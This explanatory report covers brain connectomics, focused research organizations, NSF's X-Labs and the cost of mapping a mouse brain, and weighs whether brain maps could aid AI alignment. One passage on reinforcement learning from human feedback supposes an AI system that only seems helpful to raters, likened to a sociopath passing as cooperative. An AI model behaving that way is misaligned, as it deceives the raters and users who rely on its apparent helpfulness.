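# Focused research organizations and big-science projects for speeding up neuroscience, and whether they could matter for AI safety

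## Brain wiring diagrams and why they are proposed for AI safety

A connectome is a wiring diagram of all or part of a nervous system, showing the neurons and the synapses between them. Connectomics is the set of methods for producing and studying these diagrams. Biologists have complete connectomes for a few small animals, including a roundworm and the fruit fly, but not for any mammal.

Some neuroscientists think that many of the obstacles to a mammalian connectome are organizational. The work needs dozens of engineers and biologists pursuing a single goal, and university laboratories are poorly suited to assembling such teams. One suggested remedy is the focused research organization (FRO), a time-limited nonprofit with a full-time team, run like a start-up, that builds one defined tool or dataset for public use. Another is a large coordinated government program. A smaller group thinks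 the work is urgent because the wiring of mammalian brains might show how evolution makes animals that bond, cooperate and care for their young, and engineers might use that knowledge to make advanced AI systems safe.

### Neurons, synapses and the wiring between them

A neuron is a cell that collects signals, combines them and passes a signal on. It receives input mostly through branching fibers called dendrites and sends output along another fiber, the axon, which also branches and may run a long way from the cell body. The junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next is called a synapse. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds* that a single neuron can connect with thousands of others, and that chains of neurons carry signals from the senses to the muscles.

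Anatomists have drawn neurons since the late nineteenth century, when Camillo Golgi found a stain that colored a few cells at random. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to work out that signals travel through the brain in one direction, but he drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A connectome includes every connection, which removes this bias but makes any particular pathway much harder to pick out.

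"Connectome" is also used more loosely for maps of the connections between whole regions of the brain. The Human Connectome Project, which began in 2010 with US government money, used MRI scanners to make maps of this kind. They don't show individual neurons, so they cannot replace the synapse-level diagrams that the AI safety argument depends on.

### How researchers make a connectome

Mapping at this level destroys the brain, so it begins after death. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place. Electron microscopy is the long-standing method for seeing synapses. Technicians either cut the tissue into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair and image each one, or image the top of a solid block, shave off a layer and repeat. The layers have to be thin because tissue above or below a fiber would otherwise blur it. Expansion microscopy, a newer method,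 swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve finer details. It also preserves molecular labels that help distinguish cell types. Electron microscopy loses most of these labels.

Either way, the result is an enormous stack of images. Software aligns them and then divides them into separate neurons by following each outline from one image to the next, which is called segmentation. Where an axon is very thin or a section has torn, the software may split one neuron in two or merge two neurons into one. Even a small mistake can have a large effect, since a single merge assigns all of one neuron's connections to another. People therefore check the segmentation and correct it, which is called proofreading. The last step is annotation, in which researchers label the cells by type and the synapses by the chemical they probably use.

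The map of the adult fruit fly brain shows these steps in practice. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, started from electron microscope images of one female fly that another team had already released. They realigned the images, segmented them automatically and opened the segmentation to proofreaders online. Fly laboratories around the world first proofread the neurons that interested them. Central teams at Princeton and Cambridge then did most of the rest, with help from volunteers. The finished map has 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses between them and more than 8,400 cell types. This is a small piece of evidence for the organizational argument, because the laboratories' voluntary work followed their own research interests and central teams had to finish the map.

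### From worm to human

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the nervous systems that researchers have mapped. Most of the figures below come from it.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Furthest synapse-level mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | about 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | complete, in several individuals |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ | complete, in a female and a male |
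| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 mm³ | about 1 mm³ of visual cortex, partly proofread |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.2 million mm³ | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 104 cells proofread at first release |

The first worm map, from 1986, combined data from several animals. The newest map, of a male fly, covers the nerve cord as well as the brain. *Male CNS Connectome*, from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia research campus in Virginia, describes it as one seamless map of a single animal. The brain and cord together contain 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release of September 2026. The larval zebrafish is a vertebrate, like the mouse, but has fewer neurons than the fly, roughly 100,000. Several teams have imaged its whole brain, and as of 2025 proofreaders were still at work.

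Neuron counts understate the step from fly to mouse. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons but more than 10,000 times the length of wiring, by a Wellcome Trust estimate that Balwit quotes in *Barcoding Brains*, because mammalian neurons are bigger and reach further. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex in the table holds about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many as a fly's entire brain, but is only about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain by the round figure planners use (measured volumes run from 420 to 460 cubic millimeters). The human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as the mouse's and, by NIH's count, over 100 trillion connections. Nobody has a practical plan for mapping all of it at this resolution, and near-term proposals concern mice and other small mammals.

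### What the wiring leaves out

A wiring diagram shows the routes that signals can take. It shows much less about how strong a signal will be when it arrives or what effect it will have. Those depend on receptors, on the channels that make a neuron more or less excitable, and on chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can change the state of a whole circuit without altering its visible structure.

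The worm is a cautionary case because its connectome has been available for forty years, yet Jain and Lichtman concede that a synthesis tying together genes, wiring and behavior has proved elusive. Zanichelli and colleagues review an experiment that suggests part of the reason. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses in other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also communicate by releasing substances outside their synapses.

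Results from the fly are more encouraging. Shiu and colleagues built a simulation of the fly brain directly from its connectome, with only one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 91% of 164 experimental predictions were correct, mostly about feeding and grooming. These are innate behaviors, the sort that researchers studying drives would want to explain. But biologists already knew both circuits well, and the modelers used the feeding circuit to set the adjustable number. So wiring can carry a good deal of information about function, at least in an insect, but no one has yet run a comparable test on the deep circuits of a mammal.

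### Alignment and reward signals

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. It is a problem because developers train most of a modern system's behavior rather than writing it by hand. They start with a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values, and change those values little by little so that a score improves. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward. The system tries things, receives a number for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. The same learning procedure works for different goals, so it will learn chess or Go depending on the reward signal.

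Success is much harder to specify for a chatbot than for a board game. A common approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rate answers and trains the model toward the answers they prefer. But raters judge only what they can see, so their ratings may not distinguish a system that is helpful from one that only seems helpful. Adam Marblestone, a co-founder of Convergent Research, which sets up FROs, and Andrew Payne, who leads the brain-mapping FRO E11 Bio, raise this problem in a proposal for the think tank IFP. They compare the danger to a sociopath who can pass for cooperative but does not really care about other people. As a remedy, they suggest looking at how brains generate rewards.

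### Circuits that learn and circuits that steer

The idea rests on a division of the brain into two parts. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a series on AI systems that would work somewhat as brains do, classifies more than 90% of the human brain by volume as learning circuitry, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. This circuitry produces nothing useful at first and becomes useful through experience. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, does not learn from scratch. It contains the steering circuits, which are mostly deep in the brain and supply innate drives and reward signals.

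A squirrel's cortex and a human cortex are broadly similar learning machines. But squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to care about social standing, according to Byrnes mainly because their steering circuits reward different things. Steering circuits can also produce behavior without any learning. In mice, a dark shape expanding overhead, which usually means a bird, triggers escape through a connection in the brainstem.

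A drive in this sense differs from a goal such as "I want to get out of debt", which depends on learned concepts. The drive is whatever innate circuitry makes such things feel worth wanting. Marblestone, drawing on Byrnes, argues in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that AI research has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals. If so, steering circuits are the part of the brain from which AI developers have the most left to learn.

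Both mammalian samples in the table above are cortex, so the largest finished pieces come from the part of the brain that matters least to this argument. If steering circuits are mostly innate, they should vary less between animals than cortex does, so a map of a single mouse would reveal more about drives than about memories. Both points assume that the two-part picture is roughly right. Marblestone, who favors it, calls it "far from validated in its details."

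### The claim in five links

Put together, the case for connectomics as AI safety work is a chain:

1. The right kind of organization removes a bottleneck in brain mapping.
2. A map of a mammalian brain therefore arrives years sooner than it otherwise would.
3. Researchers can learn from the map how the brain builds its drives, including the cooperative ones.
4. AI developers can use that knowledge in their own systems.
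5. The knowledge reaches them before they make the decisions it should inform.

IFP's proposal for publicly funded maps of five small-mammal brains depends on all of these, and they need quite different kinds of evidence. Whether an FRO removes a bottleneck depends on what the bottleneck is, as well as on what FROs have achieved before. If the obstacle is a staining method that does not yet work, better management may not help much. If it is proofreading, improvements in AI segmentation could remove it for everyone, including ordinary laboratories. That would help complete the map but weaken the argument that a special organization was necessary, because an FRO speeds up the work only if the map is finished sooner than it would have been anyway.

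Whether this work is useful for AI depends on how people build advanced systems. Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk that if large language models prove sufficient without the continual learning that brains do, Byrnes's model would be of little use for AI safety. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not apply to a superintelligence.

A brain map can inform the decisions in question only if it is finished early enough to allow for the translation lag, which is the time between finishing the map and having a result that AI developers can use. Faster mapping brings the finish date forward but doesn't directly shorten the lag. An FRO that saves five years on the map therefore makes the difference between late and in time only if the result would otherwise have been less than five years late. In the same essay, Marblestone guesses that working out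 the brain's steering system would require new mapping projects and new research groups, and would "likely take more than a few years to bear fruit."

If any link fails, the argument that brain wiring diagrams would help with AI safety fails too, however strong the other links are. Even a superb map would not help with alignment if nobody could apply it to AI. Moderate doubts about each link also add up. If, purely for illustration, each link had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time; at 50% each, it would hold about 3% of the time. Some links can hold in part, since a good map of the hypothalamus and brainstem might teach most of what a map of the whole brain would. A one-in-three chance, or even a much smaller one, could also justify the expense if the benefit were large enough.

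A brain wiring map could also be a great help outside AI safety. NIH justifies its own mapping program by its value for basic science and for research on brain disease, including finding better targets for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease. Researchers suspect that conditions such as autism and schizophrenia involve subtle differences in wiring, which they could look for by comparing patients' brains with a healthy reference map. These uses would take a good deal more biology beyond the map itself, but they don't depend on AI developers adopting anything, and the map would still be useful for them if it came too late to influence the design of AI.

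## How a focused research organization works

Adam Marblestone developed the FRO idea at MIT with a group that included two doctoral students, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, later of E11 Bio. According to MIT, they realized only after they had begun publishing how many other fields it might suit. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) asked the next US administration to create 16 FROs in four years for about $1 billion. Brain mapping is first on their list of candidate fields.

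Rodriques and Marblestone argued that neither universities nor companies have the right incentives to build a tool that takes a team of engineers and would do the most good if everyone could use it. Universities give credit to individuals, which discourages systematic teamwork, while companies reward teamwork but have little reason to give away what they build. They proposed giving each such tool its own organization, with a chief executive, a full-time staff and $25–75 million to spend over five to seven years, roughly ten times what a typical academic grant provides. Each organization would have a fixed end date to keep it from drifting away from its purpose as it aged, and would be renewed only in exceptional cases where a second term promised as much as the first.

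Federal agencies did not take up the plan. Daniel Correa of FAS, who championed it at the time, recalls in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) that the agencies were not ready until philanthropy had answered some basic questions. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that looks for suitable problems, sets up FROs to solve them and helps oversee the FROs, mostly with donors' money. The next year they and their colleagues made the case for FROs in the *Nature* article *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. Marblestone ran Convergent until December 1, 2026, when he moved to an advisory role, according to Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology*.

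### From bottleneck to closure

Convergent's first FROs had to have 10 to 30 full-time employees, a budget of $20–50 million and a duration of three to seven years, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025). This is somewhat smaller than the 2020 plan. A team of 20 with $35 million for five years, near the middle of each range, would have $350,000 per person per year to cover salaries, equipment and materials.

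The work starts with a search for a bottleneck, a missing tool or dataset that holds back a whole field. Convergent hires fellows to survey fields, supports workshops and white papers, and asks scientists what they would build if they could think beyond their next article. Few scientists will spend time on such plans without a real prospect of money, so Convergent talks to funders at the same time. Marblestone and Gamick loosely estimate that FROs could fill perhaps 100 to 200 such gaps. Convergent Research's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) arrives at about 100 by supposing 20 crucial fields with a few bottlenecks each.

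The next step is a roadmap. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a December 2025 interview, Marblestone advises founders to explain what they will build, why it would be far better than anything available, and how it would come into wide use. A plan to investigate a question does not qualify, and a project that an existing institution could do with more money usually doesn't either. Convergent has sent all its FROs through extensive peer review, although Marblestone thinks committees should not design FROs.

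Founders work on the project full-time. Many come from academia and have never managed a large team, so Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires with industry experience. Marblestone and Gamick report that recruitment has not been an obstacle, despite an early worry that good scientists would refuse to give up academic freedom and job security, or the chance of getting rich in a start-up. They say it is hard to compete with large technology companies for some highly paid positions.

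Convergent tries to raise as much of the budget as it can before launch, because a fast-moving team that runs short of money halfway through has trouble raising more. It would also like to start some projects with only enough money to tackle the first difficulties, to find out whether a full FRO makes sense.

Setting milestones proved harder than the founders expected. Many early proposals copied the contracts of DARPA, the US defense research agency, which set numerical targets years ahead, but nobody could forecast the right targets that far in advance. FROs now keep one long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year, with go/no-go points at which the team may abandon the project. Convergent sits on FRO boards and can push for a new strategy or new executives. Revising goals this often seems sensible, but it also makes an FRO harder to judge from outside. A team can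 meet every milestone after changing them, so the fairest test is whether it achieves the aim it announced at the start.

FROs publish mostly as preprints, because journals are slow for a project that lasts a few years. Rodriques says some founders take secure funding as permission to work without worrying about publishing, which he considers a mistake because it cuts them off from feedback. FROs also have to find users, and each has a committee of experts who make introductions and advise on getting the tool adopted.

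From the start, Convergent asks teams where their work will go when the FRO ends. They might pass it to a permanent foundation, a public body or a company, or release it as open-source software. A brain-mapping FRO could hand its methods to a larger project that makes the map. By December 2025 a few FROs had become new nonprofits, and Marblestone expected the first major commercial spinouts soon.

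### Which projects need one

The table compares an FRO with the main alternatives. The entries describe usual arrangements, and individual organizations vary a good deal.

| Form | What it rewards | Length of funding | Staff | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | papers and individual credit | a few years per grant, with frequent reapplication | mostly students and postdocs, who move on | researchers publish; the university usually owns patents |
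| Venture-backed start-up | growth and eventual profit | successive rounds, while investors expect a return | full-time team, often with shares | the company |
| Permanent institute | scientific standing and the institute's own mission | open-ended | long-term scientists and engineers | the institute, which may release them freely |
| Multi-site government consortium | shared goals, alongside each site's own papers and grants | fixed program periods, sometimes renewed | separate teams at each site | each site, under the funder's sharing rules |
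| FRO | finishing one tool or dataset | three to seven years, ordinarily without renewal | 10–30 full-time specialists under one chief executive | the FRO, which releases or licenses them for wide use |

*A New Model for Science* (2022), a British briefing paper from The Entrepreneurs Network, describes FROs as a way to do work that is too big for one academic laboratory, too complex for a loose collaboration among several, and not profitable enough for investors.

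For example, Cultivarium, one of Convergent's FROs, builds tools for working with a wider range of microbes. Biotechnologists mostly work with a few familiar microbes, although others may have more useful abilities. A university researcher who tried to develop tools for an unfamiliar one could wait a long time for a good paper and the next grant. A company that needs a product within a few years would probably choose the organism it already understands. Marblestone explained the problem this way in *These ‘focused research organizations’ are taking on gaps in scientific discovery*, an article about Convergent's launch.

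Marblestone and Gamick readily say that most research does not need an FRO. Their own model of success, cheaper DNA sequencing, came about without one. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, which made new kinds of biology possible. They credit a fortunate mixture of the government's Human Genome Project, academic discovery and industry. They want FROs to do the same for smaller gaps without waiting for such luck.

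Permanent institutes are probably the closest competitor to focused research organizations. In 2003 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen put $100 million into a new brain institute, whose tightly coordinated team made an atlas of gene activity in the mouse brain. Janelia, which produced the male fly connectome, is also permanent. So a full-time engineering team can be permanent. Marblestone and Gamick reply that even well-funded centers are poorly equipped to assemble a team quickly around a newly recognized gap. This is plausible for a center whose staff and budget are already committed, but the argument is about speed, and an institute that already works on the problem may have the advantage.

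Government consortia have a mixed record. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, rebuilding.tech's proposal for independent laboratories, describes several existing US schemes for research centers as mostly loose collaborations. But the Human Genome Project was also a government effort, and it had a definite product that everyone could recognize when it was finished. A connectome is a similar kind of product.

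### How far the model has spread

By December 2025 Convergent had launched ten FROs, and more than 30 philanthropic organizations had helped fund FROs. Correa puts Convergent's total funding in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Two of the FROs, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, work on the brain. The others' subjects include software for mathematics, cheaper astronomy and the immune system's record of past disease.

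Britain's government was the first to back the model. Wu (2023) reported in *Focused Research Organizations* that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, planned to include FROs in its strategy. ARIA later paid Convergent to run an open call and a six-month residency for founders. Nearly 100 teams applied and five got places, with ideas ranging from sharing environmental data to hardware for governing AI systems. In December 2025 Marblestone expected one or two British FROs to come out of this in 2026. A separate government program gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape, which are hard to target with drugs.

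American federal funding has taken longer. In December 2025, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research, announced that it would support independent research teams under the name Tech Labs. A few months earlier, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP) had proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs". Each would have received $10–50 million a year for seven years, according to the American Institute of Physics. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* separates basic-science institutes from focused, tool-building nonprofits, which are more or less FROs.

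In May 2026 NSF launched X-Labs, a name it took from Watney, with up to $1.5 billion over ten years. Adam Russell, who runs the program, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs and liked the prospect of betting on teams instead of projects. According to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*, selected teams first get up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, which NSF calls Phase 0. Those that pass a review move to Phase 1, with $10–50 million a year for two to three years, and may then get a further term on the same conditions.

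On December 7, 2026, NSF named the first seven teams it intends to fund, all of them developing scientific instruments. One team is at MIT. Another, Theia Labs, from Convergent, wants to map proteins and sugars inside tissue one molecule at a time. A third, Qualla Labs, is a University of Chicago spinout that adapts fluorescent proteins and dyes as quantum sensors. The Chicago Quantum Exchange, which hosts Qualla, puts the intended award at up to $1.5 million. If all seven teams receive that maximum, NSF will have committed $10.5 million, or 0.7% of the program's budget. These awards are for planning, and Phase 1 for these teams is unlikely to start before about September 2027.

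X-Labs also differ from FROs in size and purpose. A large X-Lab could spend as much in a year as an FRO spends in its lifetime. NSF wants teams to go beyond papers and datasets and develop technology that private investors will back, whereas Rodriques and Marblestone designed FROs to make useful things that investors would not pay for. When NSF announced its plans, Rodriques urged it to support work that is open source or far from commercial use, because the private sector already does the rest well. A company selling a better microscope would seem to fit NSF's stated terms better than a team giving away a brain map.

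### Results outside neuroscience

Marblestone listed the main achievements in the FAS interview. In the table they stand beside the aims in Convergent Research's *Focused Research Organization Portfolio*.

| FRO | Aim | Reported by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | increase the scale of protein analysis more than 100-fold | 27-fold better cost-performance |
| EvE Bio | find the unintended targets of every approved drug | the largest map of drug–target interactions |
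| [C]Worthy | tools to measure how much carbon dioxide ocean-based methods remove | a global atlas of how well adding alkaline material to seawater would work |
| Cultivarium | make diverse microbes usable in biotechnology | automated laboratories for getting DNA into unfamiliar microbes |
| Lean FRO | software that checks mathematical proofs | software that AI companies use in mathematics |

Several of these would be respectable results for any organization only a few years old. However, the list comes from the model's co-inventor, and most of the entries are outputs, such as released datasets. Outputs are easier to count than changes in how a field works, which Marblestone and Gamick say they want. The gain in protein analysis is large but still well short of the hundredfold aim.

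Lean has the best claim to wide influence. It is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, and AI developers now use it to check what their systems produce. Marblestone says it has helped new companies reach valuations above a billion dollars. But Lean was already a useful platform when Convergent identified it, and demand from AI companies would probably have attracted money to it anyway. The FRO may have made Lean better or more widely available sooner, though it is hard to say how much sooner.

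Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments", but nobody seems to have compared FROs with other ways of spending the same money. A fair test would compare an FRO with $35 million in ordinary grants, or the same sum given to an existing institute, spent on the same problem. Ten FROs in very different fields, most of them unfinished, are not enough to make that comparison.

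Such studies are possible. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, has examined the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's practice of giving outstanding scientists stable support that isn't tied to particular projects. Correa reports that Azoulay found this practice played a significant role in generating novel research. A similar study of FROs could follow the teams that ARIA turned down, or those that NSF drops after the planning phase, and record which projects went ahead anyway and how quickly.

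### Objections

The original proposal relies heavily on a few people's judgment. An FRO spends tens of millions of dollars on one account of what a field lacks, and if the founders have picked the wrong bottleneck, good management will not make the project succeed. Donors also influence the choice. Eric and Wendy Schmidt support five of the eight FROs named in Convergent's mid-2025 portfolio, and Rodriques concedes that matching projects and teams with philanthropists has been somewhat ad hoc. Convergent consults others through surveys, open calls and peer review, but Rodriques and Marblestone also wanted program managers who would back ideas without a consensus behind them, and it is difficult to do both. If most experts agree on a bottleneck, ordinary funders are more likely to deal with it, and if they don't, the founders are more likely to be wrong.

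Correa notes that Azoulay has argued in *Science* against using government funding to expand independent laboratories, and that others fear this would hurt universities. Correa answers that X-Labs take only about 2% of NSF's budget, from a directorate that Congress created to try new approaches. This answers the objection that X-Labs take money from NSF's ordinary research grants, but the directorate could still have spent the money on something else. How the teams will be held accountable is also unsettled. ExecutiveGov reports that they will control their own staffing, partnerships, spending and intellectual property, and R&D World found in mid-2026 that NSF had not yet written the criteria for choosing Phase 1 teams. Correa wants light rules that let the public see what NSF funded and what came of it.

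A fixed term suits engineering better than open-ended discovery, and supporters of FROs mostly agree. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022) argues that federal grants tied to milestones discourage risky research, and FROs have milestones too, though they can change them. Rodriques would set the term to fit the problem, whether it needs three years or seven, but that helps only when someone can guess how long the problem will take. The 2020 memo also says that a team that discovers something interesting outside its mission should share the finding and leave the follow-up to others, which would frustrate many scientists.

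In brain mapping, the limit falls between the second and third links of the argument for AI safety. An FRO is a reasonable way to try to make imaging tissue or correcting a segmentation cheaper, because the task is bounded and the result is measurable. Learning from the finished map how a brain produces its drives is open-ended research. An FRO could fully succeed at the engineering and still leave that research to laboratories with the usual grants and incentives.

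Upkeep after an FRO closes is the least tested part of the model, because so few FROs have finished. Data need storage, software needs updates, and laboratory methods need suppliers and people who know how to use them. Convergent's answer is to plan the handover early, and the 2020 memo suggested facilities that would host an FRO's tools and datasets. A company might maintain a tool well but charge more than academic laboratories can afford, which would defeat much of the FRO's purpose. A brain map would especially need continued funding, because proofreading and annotation can continue long after the images are public.

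## What it costs to map a mouse brain, step by step

Most estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse brain start from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study by the British charity Wellcome, which funds medical research. The study assumed that the mapping would use electron microscopes and proposed a timeline of 10 to 15 years. It identified manual proofreading as the most expensive and time-consuming step, which would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology available at the time.

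*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) reports Wellcome's cost estimates of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also draws on Wellcome and adds an estimate of $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images.

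Payne's proofreading figures are inconsistent. At $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years, proofreading would cost $14–30 billion, but Payne gives the total as $7–21 billion. Schons gives the same total, so the annual figure is probably wrong, and $1–1.4 billion a year would fit. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain, as do Zanichelli and colleagues. By the figures above, its share is about 86% at the low end of the range and 95% at the high end, so it is still by far the largest cost.

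| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can fail | Estimated cost for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staining | a fixed brain | a hard block with dark cell membranes | uneven stain | no separate estimate |
| Cutting | the block | about 250,000 thin sections | lost or folded sections | no separate estimate |
| Imaging | the sections | 0.5–1 million terabytes of images | slow or idle microscopes | $200–300 million |
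| Alignment and segmentation | the images | draft neurons and synapses | split and merged neurons | about $800 million |
| Proofreading | the draft neurons | corrected neurons | errors that people miss | $7–21 billion |
| Storage | images and reconstructions | data that others can use | data too large to keep or search | from about $11 million on disk to over $1 billion in the cloud |

### From a brain to a stack of images

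Brain tissue shows little contrast under an electron microscope, so technicians soak it in osmium, a heavy metal that makes cell membranes look dark. They then embed it in hard plastic so that a diamond knife can cut it. The osmium has to reach the middle of the brain without overloading the outside. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 article that made the case for a mouse connectome, named uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimeter of tissue as one of the main hurdles. The chemicals are a minor expense, but a bad stain is costly, mostly because it may not become apparent until much later, and then the team has to start again with another mouse.

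The next few steps are best documented for the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex that the US government's MICrONS program mapped. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes cutting it into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometers thick. The machine cut automatically, but people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Software can usually follow an axon across one missing section, but after a longer gap the axon may have several plausible continuations.

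The team mostly succeeded. About 0.1% of the sections are missing from the part they reconstructed, and no two missing sections are adjacent. They had to trim the block again and change the knife partway through, which left two pieces that the software segmented separately. A smaller dataset from the mouse hippocampus is less complete. According to *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, it lacks 39 of 2,048 sections, including five in a row, which leaves a gap of about 225 nanometers, wider than some axons.

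A block one centimeter long would make 250,000 sections of this thickness, each much larger than those from the cubic millimeter. A loss rate of 0.1% would mean 250 missing sections, which might be tolerable if they were scattered, but a long run of consecutive losses would interrupt every axon that crossed it. Researchers have already imaged a centimeter-size section of a mouse hemisphere at the same resolution, according to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*, but cutting 250,000 such sections without a serious gap is much harder. IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which favors light microscopy, refers to "massive unsolved sample processing challenges" in the electron microscope approach.

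Imaging is slower than cutting but more predictable. Five customized microscopes took about six months to photograph the cubic millimeter, or 2.5 microscope-years. At that speed, a brain 500 times larger would take 1,250 microscope-years, or more than 60 years on Wellcome's 20 machines. Wellcome's five-year schedule therefore requires microscopes roughly 12 times as fast. Microscopes that scan with many electron beams at once are one way to reach that speed, but they are expensive. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* is about a project that requested £15.2 million for equipment, centered on the UK's first microscope of this kind. A laboratory can buy more of them, though, and a breakdown delays the project but usually doesn't ruin the brain.

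### From images to draft neurons

The microscopes produce small overlapping pictures, about 95 million of them for the part of the cubic millimeter that the team reconstructed. Software stitches these into whole sections and stacks the sections roughly in order. Neural networks then estimate how far each pixel has shifted between adjacent sections and correct for it. This works well even around cracks and folds but cannot restore tissue hidden inside a fold. Bae and colleagues found that large folds were the main cause of reconstruction errors, so careless cutting increases the cost of proofreading years later.

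Segmentation already works well for dendrites, which are relatively thick. In the cubic millimeter, the software attached about 99% of incoming synapses to the right cell before anyone corrected it. It detected 524 million synapses, and the team estimates that 96% of those detections were real and that it found 89% of the synapses present.

Axons cause most of the trouble. In the hippocampus dataset, the software traced an average of 108 micrometers of axon between errors. At that rate, it would make about 175 errors in the longest excitatory axon that proofreaders have followed in the cubic millimeter, which runs for 18.9 millimeters. Developers can adjust the software to make fewer merges but more splits. *Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* did this because proofreaders find splits easier to repair.

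### Storing the images

The cubic millimeter produced about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of raw images. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, so at that rate it would produce about an exabyte (a million terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues use the same figure, while Wellcome estimated half that.

Estimates of the cost of storing the images differ more than a thousandfold. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) calculates that images with a resolution of 18 nanometers in each direction would fill 85.7 petabytes. At $11 per terabyte, hard disks to hold them would cost under $1 million, and disks for an exabyte would cost $11 million. Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Much of the difference is probably that cloud customers pay rent for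 as long as the data exist, as well as paying for backup and access, while the price of a disk leaves out the people and electricity needed to run it.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold, which would bring an exabyte down to about 8 petabytes. They caution that searching and analyzing such a large connectome would still be a problem. Payne suggests processing images as they arrive and keeping a more compact version. That saves money, but a team that throws away the originals may be unable to segment them again when better software appears.

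### How much proofreading a mouse brain needs

By September 2024, people and programs had made 1,046,656 corrections to the cubic millimeter, and 1,433 of its neurons had proofread axons. In round numbers, a million edits for 1,500 cells is about 670 edits each. At that rate, 70 million neurons would need about 47 billion. (The unrounded counts give 51 billion.)

Bae and colleagues report that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon-extending edits a week, or about one every five minutes. At that pace, someone working 2,000 hours a year would make 24,000 edits, so 47 billion edits would take almost 2 million years of work, about 20 times Wellcome's estimate of 100,000. That estimate would be right if proofreaders made an edit every 15 seconds, or if the average neuron needed only about 34 edits.

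The extrapolation is crude and probably overstates the work in some ways. More than 164,000 of the edits were automatic. Others weren't needed to finish those 1,433 cells. The software had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects, and the team separated nearly all of them so that anyone could study them. Proofreaders also corrected another 1,188 neurons, but only their dendrites. And separating two merged axons improves both cells, so a team that is proofreading everything gets more out of each edit.

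The sum is too low in other ways. Tracing stops where an axon leaves the cubic millimeter, but in a whole brain someone would have to follow it to its end. Many of the 1,433 axons are also incompletely traced within the volume. All these cells come from visual cortex, and neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem may be easier or harder to trace.

Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years also lies between two figures scaled up from the male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* puts the fly's proofreading at 44 person-years, done by 29 experts over three years, or about half an hour per neuron. A mouse has about 420 times as many neurons, which would mean 18,500 person-years. But it has more than 10,000 times the length of wiring, and scaling by length gives at least 440,000.

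Schons says proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more and cost about $1,000. At that rate, the whole brain would take 1.4 million person-years and cost $70 billion, several times Wellcome's highest figure. IFP, by contrast, estimates that the conventional approach would take "hundreds of person years", which is hard to reconcile with any of these calculations. Nobody has proofread a large enough piece of mammalian brain to narrow the range much, but even the lowest estimate, based on the fly, would take 1,000 people 18 years.

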